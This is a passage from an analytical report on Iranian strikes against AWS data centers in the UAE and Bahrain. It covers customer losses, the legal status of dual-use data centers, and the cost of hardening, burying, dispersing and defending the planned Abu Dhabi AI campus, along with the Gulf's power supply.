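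The arithmetic behind the design shows what went wrong. Suppose each of three zones is down 1% of the time, and that the failures are independent, meaning that trouble in one zone makes trouble in another no more likely. The chance that two or more are down together is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

Expected downtime of 0.03% is about 2.6 hours a year, compared with 88 hours for a single zone. But that figure is only valid if zones fail independently, and an attacker who wants to disable a region will hit several. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an attack that knocks out two zones for six months. That adds 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, to expected downtime, more than 30 times the figure for ordinary faults. The 2% is illustrative, but even a much smaller risk of attack would add more expected downtime than ordinary faults do.

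The weakness is greater at an AI campus. The UAE-US AI Campus is roughly 5 km by 5 km, which is smaller than the area a cloud region normally covers. A company that trains models there can limit data loss by saving its work regularly and keeping copies abroad, but it can't keep a spare set of chips, which make up most of the site's cost.

### What customers lost

The March AWS outage quickly affected the general public. Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank reported disruptions, as did the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan and the data company Snowflake. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app that millions of UAE residents use, also went down. AWS advised customers to move their workloads out of the Middle East.

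Some customers, often government agencies, banks and health care providers, couldn't legally move certain data abroad because data residency rules require them to keep it inside the country. Christian describes their position as a choice between waiting out the failure and breaking the law. Beforehand, they could have stored a second copy with a different cloud company in the same country, which would have protected them from a strike on Amazon but not from a wider attack on the UAE. Christian expects governments may eventually have to amend the rules to allow backups abroad.

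Bahrain had relied especially heavily on AWS. It had moved about 85% of its government data to AWS's Bahrain region since 2019, according to AWS publications cited in DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*. How much of that data had copies elsewhere is not public.

AWS grew steadily more pessimistic about recovery. In early March it warned that recovery would be "prolonged", and in April it expected repairs to take several months. On 30 April it said the UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications. On 15 September, eleven days after Bloomberg reported that the Gulf's plans were still going ahead, AWS announced that some of the losses were permanent.

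In the UAE, AWS could not restore access to data and resources that customers had kept only in mec1-az2, the zone that drones hit first. Work continued on the other two zones and the equipment they share, so the zone that was still running normally in early March also needed repair or recovery work. This is consistent with how much the zones depend on one another. In Bahrain, AWS could not restore anything that customers had kept only in the region. Damage had spread across several zones and exceeded what the backup design could withstand, as InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) also reported.

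AWS's notices were about existing data and resources, though the headline of AFP's *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) could suggest that Amazon had given up on both countries. AWS promised to replace the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and to give an update "in the coming months". For Bahrain, it expressed a long-term commitment and promised an update in early 2027, but did not promise to rebuild. AWS said most customers had already moved using backups or data they could still reach, but it gave no count of those who hadn't.

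There appears to have been no later update on either region by early December. An update on the UAE region would be more informative, because a reopening date would show that Amazon is willing to put new servers in a country where drones destroyed its old ones.

### Iran's threats

About ten days after the March strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim warned American technology companies, according to SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group. On 31 March the IRGC named 18 companies as targets. MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain* lists ten of them: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon, Intel, IBM, Tesla, Oracle, Nvidia and G42. W.Media adds Cisco. All eleven are American except G42, and they include four of the six partners in Stargate UAE.

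In early April, Iranian military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari threatened in a video that if the United States struck Iran's power plants, Iran would destroy energy and technology facilities across the region that had American shareholders. The video showed a satellite image of the Stargate UAE construction site, which, according to the on-screen text, Iran could see even though Google had hidden it. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argued that the threat was more than rhetoric because the IRGC had already struck commercial data centers.

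The threat was conditional, and events in July partly tested it. After the US struck a nuclear power plant that Iran was building at Darkhovin, the IRGC announced that it was retaliating against Amazon in Bahrain. There is no public report of a strike on the Abu Dhabi campus, then or since. Iran may have been saving the larger target, doubted that it could get through the UAE's defenses, or decided that an unfinished power plant didn't meet the threat's condition. The absence of a reported strike is mildly reassuring, but Iran's more recent threats explicitly include data centers that are still being built.

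### How to judge a site's exposure

American ownership is the most obvious risk factor. Every data center that Iran is known to have damaged belonged to Amazon or hosted its systems. But Microsoft, Google and Oracle also run cloud regions in the Middle East and were on the same list. Apart from the debris at Oracle's building, there are no public reports of damage to their facilities. It is unclear why Amazon has taken nearly all the hits. All four companies share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, so military business alone doesn't explain it.

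Outsiders can rarely establish whether armed forces use a particular building. Military use can change a building's legal status, and Iran justifies attacks by claiming such use. A prospective tenant can at least ask the operator whether any military or intelligence customer shares the site. If the operator refuses to answer, the tenant should assume that Iran will decide for itself whether the site has military users.

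A data center near a military base is also at risk from weapons aimed at other targets. In Bahrain, which hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, a near miss damaged an AWS facility in March. The Abu Dhabi campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which the US Air Force uses. Investors should measure the distance from the base to each data hall, because a stray drone is a much bigger concern at 2 km than at 20 km. Debris from successful interceptions can travel further. In early April, debris started a fire at the UAE's Habshan gas facilities, and an incident at Ajban the same day injured 12 people, according to Airwars.

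The farther a site is from Iran, the more time defenders have to shoot down a drone. Abu Dhabi, Bahrain and Dammam, where Humain has one of its sites, are all about 240 km from the Iranian coast, which a drone flying at 180 km/h covers in 80 minutes. Riyadh is about 600 km away, so the same drone would take more than three hours. Oxagon, on the Red Sea, is more than 1,000 km from Iran. Distance helps less against ballistic missiles, which cover all these distances in minutes. Riyadh is also within reach of the Houthis, so it is less safe than it would seem from its distance to Iran alone.

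By these measures, Stargate UAE is probably the most exposed of the large projects. It has American partners and a base nearby, it is close to Iran, and Iran has singled it out on video. Oxagon looks the least exposed, but it won't have capacity until 2028. Humain's Dammam site is as close to Iran as Abu Dhabi is, but it is Saudi-owned and Iran has not threatened it by name. Its exposure could rise if American companies move in.

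Data centers usually have their cooling units and generators in the open, and an attacker can shut one down by destroying enough of that equipment without touching the servers, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times.

### Are data centers lawful targets?

The law of armed conflict applies to Iran's strikes regardless of who started the war. It divides objects into military objectives and civilian objects, which nobody may deliberately attack. The most thorough analysis so far is Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, published in March, so it covers only the first strikes.

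A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. A data center that processes military intelligence or runs targeting software would easily qualify, but one that only stores personnel files for civilian park rangers would not, even if the army employs them. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon isn't enough to make an Amazon data center a military objective, because the particular building has to serve the military or be about to.

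The evidence on whether these particular buildings handled US military work is poor. The US military does use AWS to run Maven, a software system made by Palantir, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. News organizations have also reported that the military used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence work during the strikes on Iran. But US rules generally require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, unless an official authorizes an exception. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that classified and sensitive work stays in the United States, though contractors' data and other non-operational material could have been at the damaged sites. AWS did not answer directly when DefenseScoop asked.

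If armed forces did use the Gulf servers, they more likely ran AI software there than stored data, according to Just Security, because being close to the fighting reduces delay. The article presents this as speculation. It is also possible that the armed forces of another country involved in the war used them.

Iran's explanation weakens its legal case. Iranian media reported that the purpose of the March attack was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy. An attacker has to establish that role before it fires, and the prevailing view is that it must treat an object as civilian when in doubt. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) takes the legal question seriously but finds nothing on the public record to show that the strikes were lawful.

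The main dispute is over dual-use buildings, which serve civilian and military customers at once. Under the dominant legal view, military use can make the entire building a military objective, as the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026). Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian part of the building counts as civilian harm. If 5% of a data center's servers do military work, the United States and Israel would not count damage to the other 95%, because a bomb can't separate them from the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count it, and would also require the attacker to look for a less destructive method, such as a cyberattack on the military servers alone.

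The American position therefore suits Iran better, provided that Iran can show military use. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, went further on television and called any infrastructure that is "commingled" and moves military hardware a legitimate target. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* called this only partly correct and said it left out most of the legal test. The US would do better not to argue for such a loose standard if it wants American companies to build data centers within range of Iran.

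Under both views, some harm outside the building counts. If losing a data center shuts down hospital systems and patients die, those deaths count as long as the attacker could have foreseen them. Being unable to open a banking app does not count unless it leads to physical harm such as hunger. If the military data is also stored in three other places, destroying one copy achieves little, so less civilian harm is enough to make the attack excessive.

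The later strikes are harder to justify legally than the first ones. An attacker has to assess each building separately, so putting 18 companies on a list doesn't make their buildings military objectives. Retaliation for Darkhovin doesn't make a data center a military objective either. The AWS region in Bahrain had been offline since April, so it is difficult to see what military work the July strikes could have interrupted there, unless the armed forces were using Batelco's building at Askar for something else. Stargate UAE isn't running yet, so to justify striking it, Iran would need good grounds for believing that armed forces were going to use it.

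SMEX takes the firmer position that data centers should not be lawful targets at all, but it also asks operators to take precautions so that they don't become such targets. Armed forces could stay off commercial servers, use physically separate ones, or at least avoid sharing buildings with hospitals and banks. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the unsettled question of whether governments or cloud companies should be responsible for this separation. Until somebody settles it, a bank in Abu Dhabi has little way of knowing whether another tenant has made the data center it uses a target.

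### Did alignment with Washington draw the fire?

One explanation for the strikes is that the Gulf states provoked them by siding with the United States. Iran's statements support this. The IRGC claimed it attacked Amazon because the company supported the US military. Markovic also connects the strikes on the UAE and Bahrain with the American bases there.

The main objection is that Iran also hit many sites with no clear American connection, such as airports, ports and homes. Gorman interprets the strikes as an attempt to frighten the region, cause economic pain and pressure Washington to stop. On that account, a data center is a good target whoever owns it, because banks and delivery apps depend on it.

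The objection is right about the war as a whole but less convincing about data centers. Some of the apparently civilian targets had American connections. Bellingcat notes that Jebel Ali in Dubai is one of the US Navy's busiest ports in the Middle East. Alignment with the US can also mean either hosting its bases or signing AI agreements with it. The bases are decades older than the AI agreements, and Iran attacked Kuwait and Qatar, which have bases but no AI campus on the scale of Abu Dhabi's. So the UAE would very probably have come under fire without any AI deal, but the deal put a large, expensive and recognizably American project within Iran's reach.

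Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, all Chinese companies, have cloud data centers in the Middle East, according to Christian, and there is no public report of Iran striking one. I think ownership probably affects which data centers Iran chooses, which would also fit with the names on the IRGC's list. The lack of reported strikes is weak evidence, though, since there are few Chinese sites and Iran hasn't hit most of the American ones either. Abu Dhabi can do little about any risk that comes from ownership, because its agreement with Washington restricts who may use the campus.

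## Protecting a site and what it costs

Abu Dhabi has little control over who uses its campus, but it can still change where and how most of the campus is built. Officials began reviewing the plans soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf states. On 11 September 2026, Reuters reported that they would probably split up the campus.

### The revised plan for the campus

Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that the 5 GW project would probably become a network of data centers across the UAE instead of a single 26-square-kilometer campus. Work on the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, would continue, with changes to protect it from air attack. Reuters cited six unnamed sources, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, though fewer of them vouched for the details than for the main point.

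| What the sources told Reuters | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| Officials are revising the plan | 6 |
| The project will probably become a network of sites, and officials are considering air defenses and some underground construction | 4 |
| The redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment | 3 |
| The first phase continues with added protection, and the rest probably goes to several locations | 2 |
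| Officials are considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data | 2 |
| Blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling are likely | 1 |

Only one source reports the concrete and backup equipment, but the claim is plausible because these are the most ordinary measures on the list. The sources differ slightly on whether air defense is under consideration or already part of the redesign.

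G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" to meet security standards. It did not deny that the plan might change, as it easily could have if it intended no changes. OpenAI again said progress was good. SoftBank declined to comment, and the UAE's technology ministry, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not respond. Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final masterplan, or how much the changes would affect costs and timing.

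Later coverage has added little. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) states the breakup as fact in its headline, but the article says that The Next Web has not confirmed the plan. The Wall Street Journal's own sources said officials had floated underground data centers with anti-drone systems nearby, according to *СМИ* (2026), a summary by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. In late October, EconoTimes was still describing a 1 GW cluster inside a 5 GW campus. In mid-November, il Giornale's *Strutture sotterranee, l’idea degli Emirati per proteggere la propria economia* (2026) still relied on Reuters for its account of the campus and reported no new decision. No new masterplan appears to have been made public by early December, about nine months after the review began.

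Bloomberg's report that work on the campus was continuing can also be true, because the only known construction is on the first phase, which Reuters' sources also expected to go ahead. Khazna has promised 200 MW in that phase by the end of December. The revision mostly concerns the other 4 GW, which nobody is known to have started building. Still, Bloomberg's account looks less impressive alongside Reuters' because the campus may never get most of its planned capacity.

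The stage of construction also limits the choices. Khazna can't bury two buildings that were already partly up a year ago, but it can put walls around them and add spare equipment. It could alter the next eight buildings more thoroughly if it hasn't started them. Every option is still open for the last 4 GW.

### Walls and blast-resistant concrete

Fences and guards don't protect a data center against drones. Operators already spend heavily on security, but mainly to keep people out. AGSI, a Washington research institute that studies the Gulf, makes this point about AWS's sites, and Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) makes it about data centers in general.

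The simplest addition is a barrier around the equipment outside the building. An exploding drone does much of its damage through blast and flying fragments, and both weaken with distance. A barrier can stop the fragments and may make the drone explode farther from the equipment. Ukraine has protected electrical transformers with rock-filled wire cages and concrete shelters. Blast-resistant concrete helps protect the building itself. It contains enough steel to bend and crack without collapsing under a load that would bring down an ordinary wall.

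Builders can put barriers around a finished site fairly quickly. A heavier roof is harder to add later because the columns and foundations have to carry it, so the owner needs to decide on it at the design stage. Neither measure makes a site safe from a large missile. Cooling units need constant airflow, so builders can't seal them in concrete.

The best-known estimate is that hardening adds 5 to 7% to costs. According to Fattah and colleagues, it comes from Integrated Security Systems, which sells ballistic and blast-proof panels, and covers features such as perimeter walls and server protection. The company has a reason to make protection sound affordable, so the true figure may be higher. Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* puts the expected increase in capital costs at 15 to 20%, but that figure also includes anti-drone systems and backup power, and it is unclear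 who made the estimate.

The cost of protection also depends on whether the percentage applies to the whole project or only to the buildings. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt is priced at $30 billion, most of it presumably for chips. Humain's Al-Saad tender suggests that a gigawatt of buildings without chips costs about $10 billion.

| Estimate | Applied to the whole $30 billion | Applied to $10 billion of buildings |
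|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7% | $1.5 to 2.1 billion | $0.5 to 0.7 billion |
| 15 to 20% | $4.5 to 6 billion | $1.5 to 2 billion |

The two estimates come to almost the same amount of money if the lower one is a percentage of the whole project's cost and the higher one is a percentage of the buildings' cost. Nobody has published enough detail to show whether this explains the difference. An investor who hears that hardening costs "only 5%" needs to know whether that means 5% of the whole project or of the buildings alone.

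### Spare power and cooling

Every large data center has spare equipment for ordinary breakdowns. If a hall needs ten cooling units, the builder might install eleven or twelve. But one explosion can destroy several units that stand side by side. To keep the hall cool after that, the operator needs a second group of units on another side of the building, with separate pipes and cables. At worst this doubles the cost of the cooling plant.

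AGSI notes that AWS's sites have redundant power, water and telecommunications. That didn't help at one site in March after firefighters cut all the power. Spare equipment is therefore much more useful if firefighters can isolate one part of a building while the rest keeps running.

New transformers take so long to arrive that a 100 MW data center without one could stand idle for years. At Stargate UAE's price, a building of that size is a $3 billion investment. A large transformer costs millions of dollars, so storing a spare away from the site is probably among the most cost-effective protections available. However, the owner has to order the spare well before an attack, and it won't help if the chips have burned.

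### Building underground

Companies in the United States, China and Europe already run data centers in old mines, bunkers and caves. In Norway, Lefdal occupies a former mineral mine, and Green Mountain's site near Stavanger occupies a former NATO ammunition store. Both sites already had space in solid rock and cold fjord water to cool the servers. Abu Dhabi is mostly flat desert, and the Gulf's surface water is warmer than 30°C in summer. Near the coast, builders also have to keep out salty groundwater.

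Heat is the main difficulty with putting a data center underground. Servers give off as much heat there as they do above ground, and the cooling system has to release it outside. Power lines also have to come in from the surface. Burial can therefore protect the chips while leaving the equipment they depend on exposed. If an attack destroys the cooling plant, the servers survive but have to shut down within minutes.

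Burying a data center is more attractive to the owner than to the customer. If a strike destroys the surface equipment, the owner still has the chips, which make up most of the investment, and can restart once that equipment is replaced. A bank that needs its payments system back that afternoon is no better off unless the site also has spare cooling.

Fuel is much easier to bury than servers because it doesn't need constant cooling. Paul Griffiths, chief executive of the company that operates Dubai's airports, told the Financial Times that the city's new airport may get underground fuel storage. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) presents this and the data center plan as part of the same response to the war. Yasir Iqbal, an analyst whom il Giornale quotes from Le Monde, expects the Gulf's next construction boom to be underground, though his forecast may hold for fuel tanks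 but not for gigawatts of servers.

The available prices again come from a seller, a bunker company cited in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. The company says that building underground costs about twice as much as building above ground, and that a shelter the size of a city block costs about $200 million before power, cooling and servers. If buildings normally cost $10 billion per gigawatt and that doubling applies, burying the remaining 4 GW would cost an extra $40 billion, and burying only 50 MW for the most sensitive users would cost an extra $500 million. The smaller project is far more plausible, and Reuters' sources spoke only of building some facilities underground.

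The mountain sites would serve a similar purpose, since officials are considering them for data such as the military's. The UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Ras Al Khaimah is roughly 100 km from the Iranian island of Qeshm, less than half Abu Dhabi's distance from Iran. Defenders there would have less warning of an attack, but thick rock makes up for much of that disadvantage. Moving military data into a mountain could also help protect the commercial sites, because Iran would have a weaker legal case for attacking a building that no armed force uses.

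Nobody has published a schedule for this work. Excavation has to come before the building work, so it would probably add a year or more to construction of a large new site. Some of that time might not delay the opening if the site would be waiting for a grid connection anyway.

### Spreading the capacity across the country

At $30 billion per gigawatt, the full campus would hold $150 billion of equipment on 26 square kilometers, near an air base that Iran has attacked. Ten sites of 500 MW would hold $15 billion each. The main advantage of dispersal is that it limits what the UAE can lose at one place. It also lets planners choose locations farther from military bases.

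Dispersal doesn't automatically reduce the average loss. If a single campus has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, and ten smaller sites with the same total capacity each have a 1% chance, independently of the others, the average loss is 1% of capacity a year in both cases.

One campus: 1% × $150 billion = $1.5 billion a year

Ten sites: 10 × 1% × $15 billion = $1.5 billion a year

The expected loss is the same, but the chance of losing at least one site in a year rises from 1% to almost 10%. The UAE would face a larger risk of a serious but survivable loss instead of a small risk of disaster, which is usually better for a government or a lender. Whether the average loss also falls depends on how Iran and the defenders respond. If Iran has a limited number of weapons, it would need to spread them over more targets, which helps, but the defenders would have to spread their interceptors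 too.

Trained models run well on a dispersed network because each user's question needs only a small group of chips, often in a single rack, and can be processed independently of other questions. If one of ten equal sites fails, software can send its users to the other nine. Answers may be slower at busy times because a tenth of the capacity is gone, but the extra distance adds little delay. A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip to a site 300 km away takes about 3 milliseconds.

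Training one large model is harder to split across sites. Thousands of chips each do part of the work, then combine their results before starting the next step, over many thousands of steps. Suppose a model has a trillion adjustable numbers and each site must send 2 terabytes of updates after every step. A connection of 1 terabit per second would take 16 seconds to carry them. If each step takes 10 seconds to compute, the chips would be idle more than half the time.

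A faster connection reduces the wait, and engineers can also have the sites exchange updates less often or keep computing while the data is moving. Training across several data centers is possible, as Google showed with one of its first Gemini models, but it requires expensive links, and a failure at one site can stop the whole run until engineers restart it from a saved copy.

The UAE already has reasons to prefer running models over training them. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described Stargate UAE as a way to connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, and G42 wants to export AI services. Neither goal requires 5 GW in one place. A developer that wanted the site for its largest training runs would lose more from the redesign.

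Spreading data centers across several sites costs more mostly because separate sites can't share substations, water supply, security staff and repair crews the way buildings on one campus can. Each new site also needs its own grid connection. If that took the 27 to 30 months that Saudi Arabia promises its investors, a site chosen in January 2027 would have full power between April and July 2029.

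The UAE is also small enough that all the sites would still be within Iran's range. AWS had already spread its UAE region over several zones, but that didn't protect it. Marks's *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* recounts that Carnegie analyst Sam Winter-Levy has repeatedly warned against concentrating American computing capacity in the Gulf. Moving 4 GW elsewhere in the UAE doesn't address that concern.

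### Air defense

Air defense is the only one of these measures that can stop a weapon before it arrives. It is also the one a data center company is least able to provide for itself, because governments control interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 is unusually well placed to get this protection because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls the company, is also the UAE's national security adviser. But an interceptor used to protect a server hall cannot also protect an airport or a desalination plant.

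No defense stops everything. Suppose that defenders shoot down each incoming drone with a probability of 95%, and that 20 drones approach. The chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If air defenses stop 95% of drones, an attack by 20 gets one through on average, so the site's walls and spare cooling have far fewer hits to withstand. Even at 99%, there is about an 18% chance that at least one gets through. Air defense and hardening are worth more together than either would be alone, because a site without hardening can fail after one hit, and a hardened site without air defense can still fail if all 20 drones hit it.

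The cost of air defense is a problem in a long war. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while the drones it may have to shoot down can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Guns and small interceptor drones are cheaper, but they cover a smaller area. ORF Middle East's *The GCC Data Centre Industry Conflict and Policy* describes continuous overhead protection as particularly difficult for large sites. Ten separate sites would probably need more guns and interceptor drones than one campus.

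Jamming uses no ammunition, but it doesn't work against every weapon and can disrupt navigation and communications nearby. An air defense battery is legally a military objective, so putting one beside a data center gives Iran a lawful target there. Defenders can reduce that risk by placing the battery farther away, though this gives the site somewhat less coverage.

Nobody has published how much it will cost to defend the UAE's data centers or when the defensive equipment will be delivered. If the state provides that equipment, much of the cost will never appear in the project's accounts, so the campus would look cheaper to investors than it is for the country.

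### Copies of data abroad

For most customers, a copy of their data in another country is the cheapest protection and the quickest to arrange. Storing 100 terabytes costs about $2,000 a month at a typical cloud price of about 2 cents per gigabyte. Keeping enough servers on standby abroad to take over immediately costs far more, though a customer can often rent servers when it needs them instead.

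The war has tested this measure better than any of the others. Amazon said that some AWS customers in the UAE recovered without a backup by copying data they could still reach after the strikes (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Customers in Bahrain could not do this after the whole AWS region there failed, so anyone who plans to copy data after an attack is relying on some of the equipment surviving.

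Data residency rules are the main obstacle to moving data abroad. The UAE has let some organizations do so while Amazon makes repairs, according to RIA Novosti's summary of the Wall Street Journal. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon had given no date for finishing the repairs, so a temporary exemption could last a long time. A permanent solution might resemble Estonia's "data embassy" in Luxembourg, where Estonia keeps copies of important government records on servers under its own legal control.

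A copy abroad may miss the last few seconds or minutes of changes, and customers need working cables to use it from the Gulf. It also doesn't help the building's owner. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers takes up about 2 terabytes and is easy to copy to another country, but the tens of thousands of chips that run it are hard to move. Good backups also make it easier for customers to leave the Gulf for good, which works against a government's efforts to attract them.

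### When hardening pays for itself

Whether hardening is worth the money depends on how much it reduces the risk. The following calculation is illustrative and treats a dollar in ten years as equal to a dollar today.

Take the middle of the 5 to 7% range, which is $1.8 billion on a $30 billion gigawatt. Over ten years, that is $180 million a year. Hardening breaks even if it reduces the expected yearly loss by the same amount:

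$180 million ÷ $30 billion = 0.6%

$180 million ÷ $3 billion = 6%

Hardening therefore pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of losing the whole gigawatt by 0.6 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.4%. A $3 billion loss, about the cost of one 100 MW building with its chips, is easier to imagine. Hardening has to cut the yearly chance of a loss that size by 6 percentage points to pay for itself. The same method gives a break-even point for the other estimates.

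| Measure | Extra cost per GW | Cost per year | Cut needed in yearly chance of a $30 billion loss | Cut needed in yearly chance of a $3 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening at 6% of the buildings' cost | $0.6 billion | $60 million | 0.2 points | 2 points |
| Hardening at 6% of the whole project's cost | $1.8 billion | $180 million | 0.6 points | 6 points |
| Hardening at 17.5% of the whole project's cost | $5.25 billion | $525 million | 1.75 points | 17.5 points |
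| Building underground at double the buildings' cost | $10 billion | $1 billion | 3.3 points | 33 points |

Cheap hardening looks sensible if the war continues. Putting a whole gigawatt of data center capacity underground is very hard to justify unless the owner thinks there is a serious chance of losing most of the chips.

These figures are averages over ten years, but the risk in any given year depends on the war. If only two of the ten years are dangerous, the 6% option has to cut the chance of a $3 billion loss by 30 points in each of them to break even. Discounting also makes hardening look worse, because the owner pays at the start and benefits later. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the reduction required in the first calculation rises from 0.6 points to about 0.9. Chips also lose value quickly, so an attack in the eighth year would destroy much less than $30 billion unless the owner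 had replaced them.

However, the calculation counts only destroyed property, and leaves out lost rent, injuries to workers, any savings on insurance, and customers who stay away because the site looks unsafe. Losing those customers may matter most to Abu Dhabi. Daniel Benaim, a former US official for the region who is now at the Middle East Institute, told Reuters that changes to harden critical infrastructure were "vitally necessary", and that every country in the region would look for ways to reduce the risk and reassure partners and investors. Hardening could pay for itself by persuading a large tenant to sign, even if it never stops a drone.

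Outsiders should be able to see some of the work, though air defenses will probably stay secret. New concrete around the cooling equipment would show in high-resolution satellite images. Burying the facilities would require excavation contracts, and dispersing them would require substations at new locations. If none of these signs has appeared by the middle of 2027 and the original campus still has only two buildings, the most likely explanation is that the other 4 GW has stalled while officials decide where to put it.

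## Checking the offer of land and energy

Gulf governments argue that AI developers can't find enough land with a power supply in the United States and Europe, while the Gulf has cheap land, abundant energy and quick permits. The National's *How the Gulf can power the AI revolution* (2025) gives the reasoning that it is "easier to move data than electrons". The governments say the projects still make sense because the war hasn't taken away any of these advantages.

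### The shortage in the United States and Europe

A data center takes about 18 months to build, but new transmission lines can take four to eight years, Pankaj Sharma of Schneider Electric told the Economist, according to EnterpriseAM. Schneider sells electrical equipment and the figures aren't for any one country, but the long wait for transmission lines explains why developers look for places that already have power. Local opposition adds to the delay. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026), a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, cites a count of dozens of US projects, worth tens of billions of dollars, that opponents have blocked or delayed. Some developers have stopped waiting for clean power. Elon Musk's xAI is spending $2.8 billion on gas turbines, according to The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*.

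In April, during the war, Adrian Cox of Deutsche Bank ranked Saudi Arabia and the UAE the third and fourth most attractive places to develop data centers, behind Virginia and Texas, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish*.

### What cheap power is worth

Before the war, industrial power in the Gulf cost around 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 25 to 40 cents in parts of Europe, according to The Next Web. The average US industrial price was a little over 8 cents in 2024. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI paused its British Stargate project because industrial electricity in Britain costs more than four times the US rate, which is consistent with these figures if British prices are in the European range. Gulf power is therefore cheaper than power in those parts of Europe, but probably no cheaper than power in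 the US.

Alexander cites much lower figures from Saudi Arabia, such as 1.1 cents for a new solar plant and 1.3 cents for a new wind farm. Those are the costs of generating power at the plant while the sun shines or the wind blows, but a data center also needs power at night and a grid to deliver it.

One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours:

Gulf: 8.76 billion × $0.11 ≈ $1.0 billion

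United States: 8.76 billion × $0.08 ≈ $0.7 billion

Europe, at the low end: 8.76 billion × $0.25 ≈ $2.2 billion

The chips and buildings for a one-gigawatt data center cost $30 billion, or $6 billion a year if the developer has to recover the cost in five years. Electricity for the data center costs $1.2 billion a year less in the Gulf than in Europe, but about $0.3 billion a year more than in the United States. The price of electricity alone therefore gives an American company no reason to build in the Gulf.

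The price of land matters even less. At a made-up price of $1 million per hectare, the campus's 26 square kilometers would cost $2.6 billion, less than 2% of the $150 billion that 5 GW would cost at Stargate UAE's price per gigawatt.

Speed is worth more, because a gigawatt of capacity that needs $6 billion a year to cover its chips and buildings loses at least that much revenue for every year it opens late. Tom's Hardware points out that Gulf governments can move quickly because they decide on energy, land, planning permission and state investment together. They also face little public opposition. Alexander attributes this to two things: political protest is rare, and household electricity tariffs are subsidized and don't rise when a data center opens.

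Abu Dhabi's recent power plants give mixed evidence on how fast plants can be built. The energy weekly MEES reports that the Al Dhafra gas plant should open in 2027, about two years after its April 2025 power contract. MEES also reports that Taweelah C, a bigger and more efficient gas plant, is due in 2029, about five years after it went out to tender in July 2024. Five years is within Sharma's range for transmission lines. Saudi Arabia promises a full grid connection within 30 months, which would be much faster than that range if the kingdom keeps its promise.

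### Where the UAE's electricity comes from

Gas supplied 66% of the UAE's electricity in 2025, nuclear 24% and solar 9%, according to Enerdata's *United Arab Emirates energy report*. The campus plan lists all three sources.

The nuclear part comes from Barakah, the only nuclear power plant in the Gulf states. The 5.6 GW plant cost roughly $5 million per megawatt, less than a third as much as the newest American reactor, according to Alexander. But Power Technology expects the UAE's nuclear capacity to stay flat until 2035. If the campus gets power from Barakah, other customers will need replacement power, most likely from gas.

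Solar power with batteries is the most ambitious part. In October 2025 Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, broke ground on 5.2 GW of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries, which should deliver a steady 1 GW. The power was originally meant to make hydrogen and ammonia for export, but most of it will now go to data centers, according to Alexander. The panels run the data centers during the day and charge the batteries, which can then supply 1 GW for 19 hours. A steady gigawatt takes 24 GWh a day, and the panels produce about 31 GWh if they average a quarter of their maximum output. A few days of dust or cloud would use up that margin, so the project needs backup.

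The Al Dhafra gas plant is meant to provide the power. It is an open-cycle plant, a type that is quick to build and start but burns more gas per kilowatt-hour because it doesn't recover its waste heat. Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing* reports that TAQA, the state-controlled utility leading the project, will also build the grid links, and that the plant is part of a 36 billion dirham ($9.8 billion) program of energy investment in Abu Dhabi.

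Two larger gas plants would supply the grid in general. Taweelah C completed its $2.1 billion financing in November 2026, according to Enerdata's *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close* (2026). One of the plant's developers is Sembcorp of Singapore, so at least one foreign company was willing to invest in an Abu Dhabi power plant during the war. The utility EtihadWE reserved turbines for the second plant in September, according to MEED's *EtihadWE reserves turbines for 2.6GW Ajman plant* (2026).

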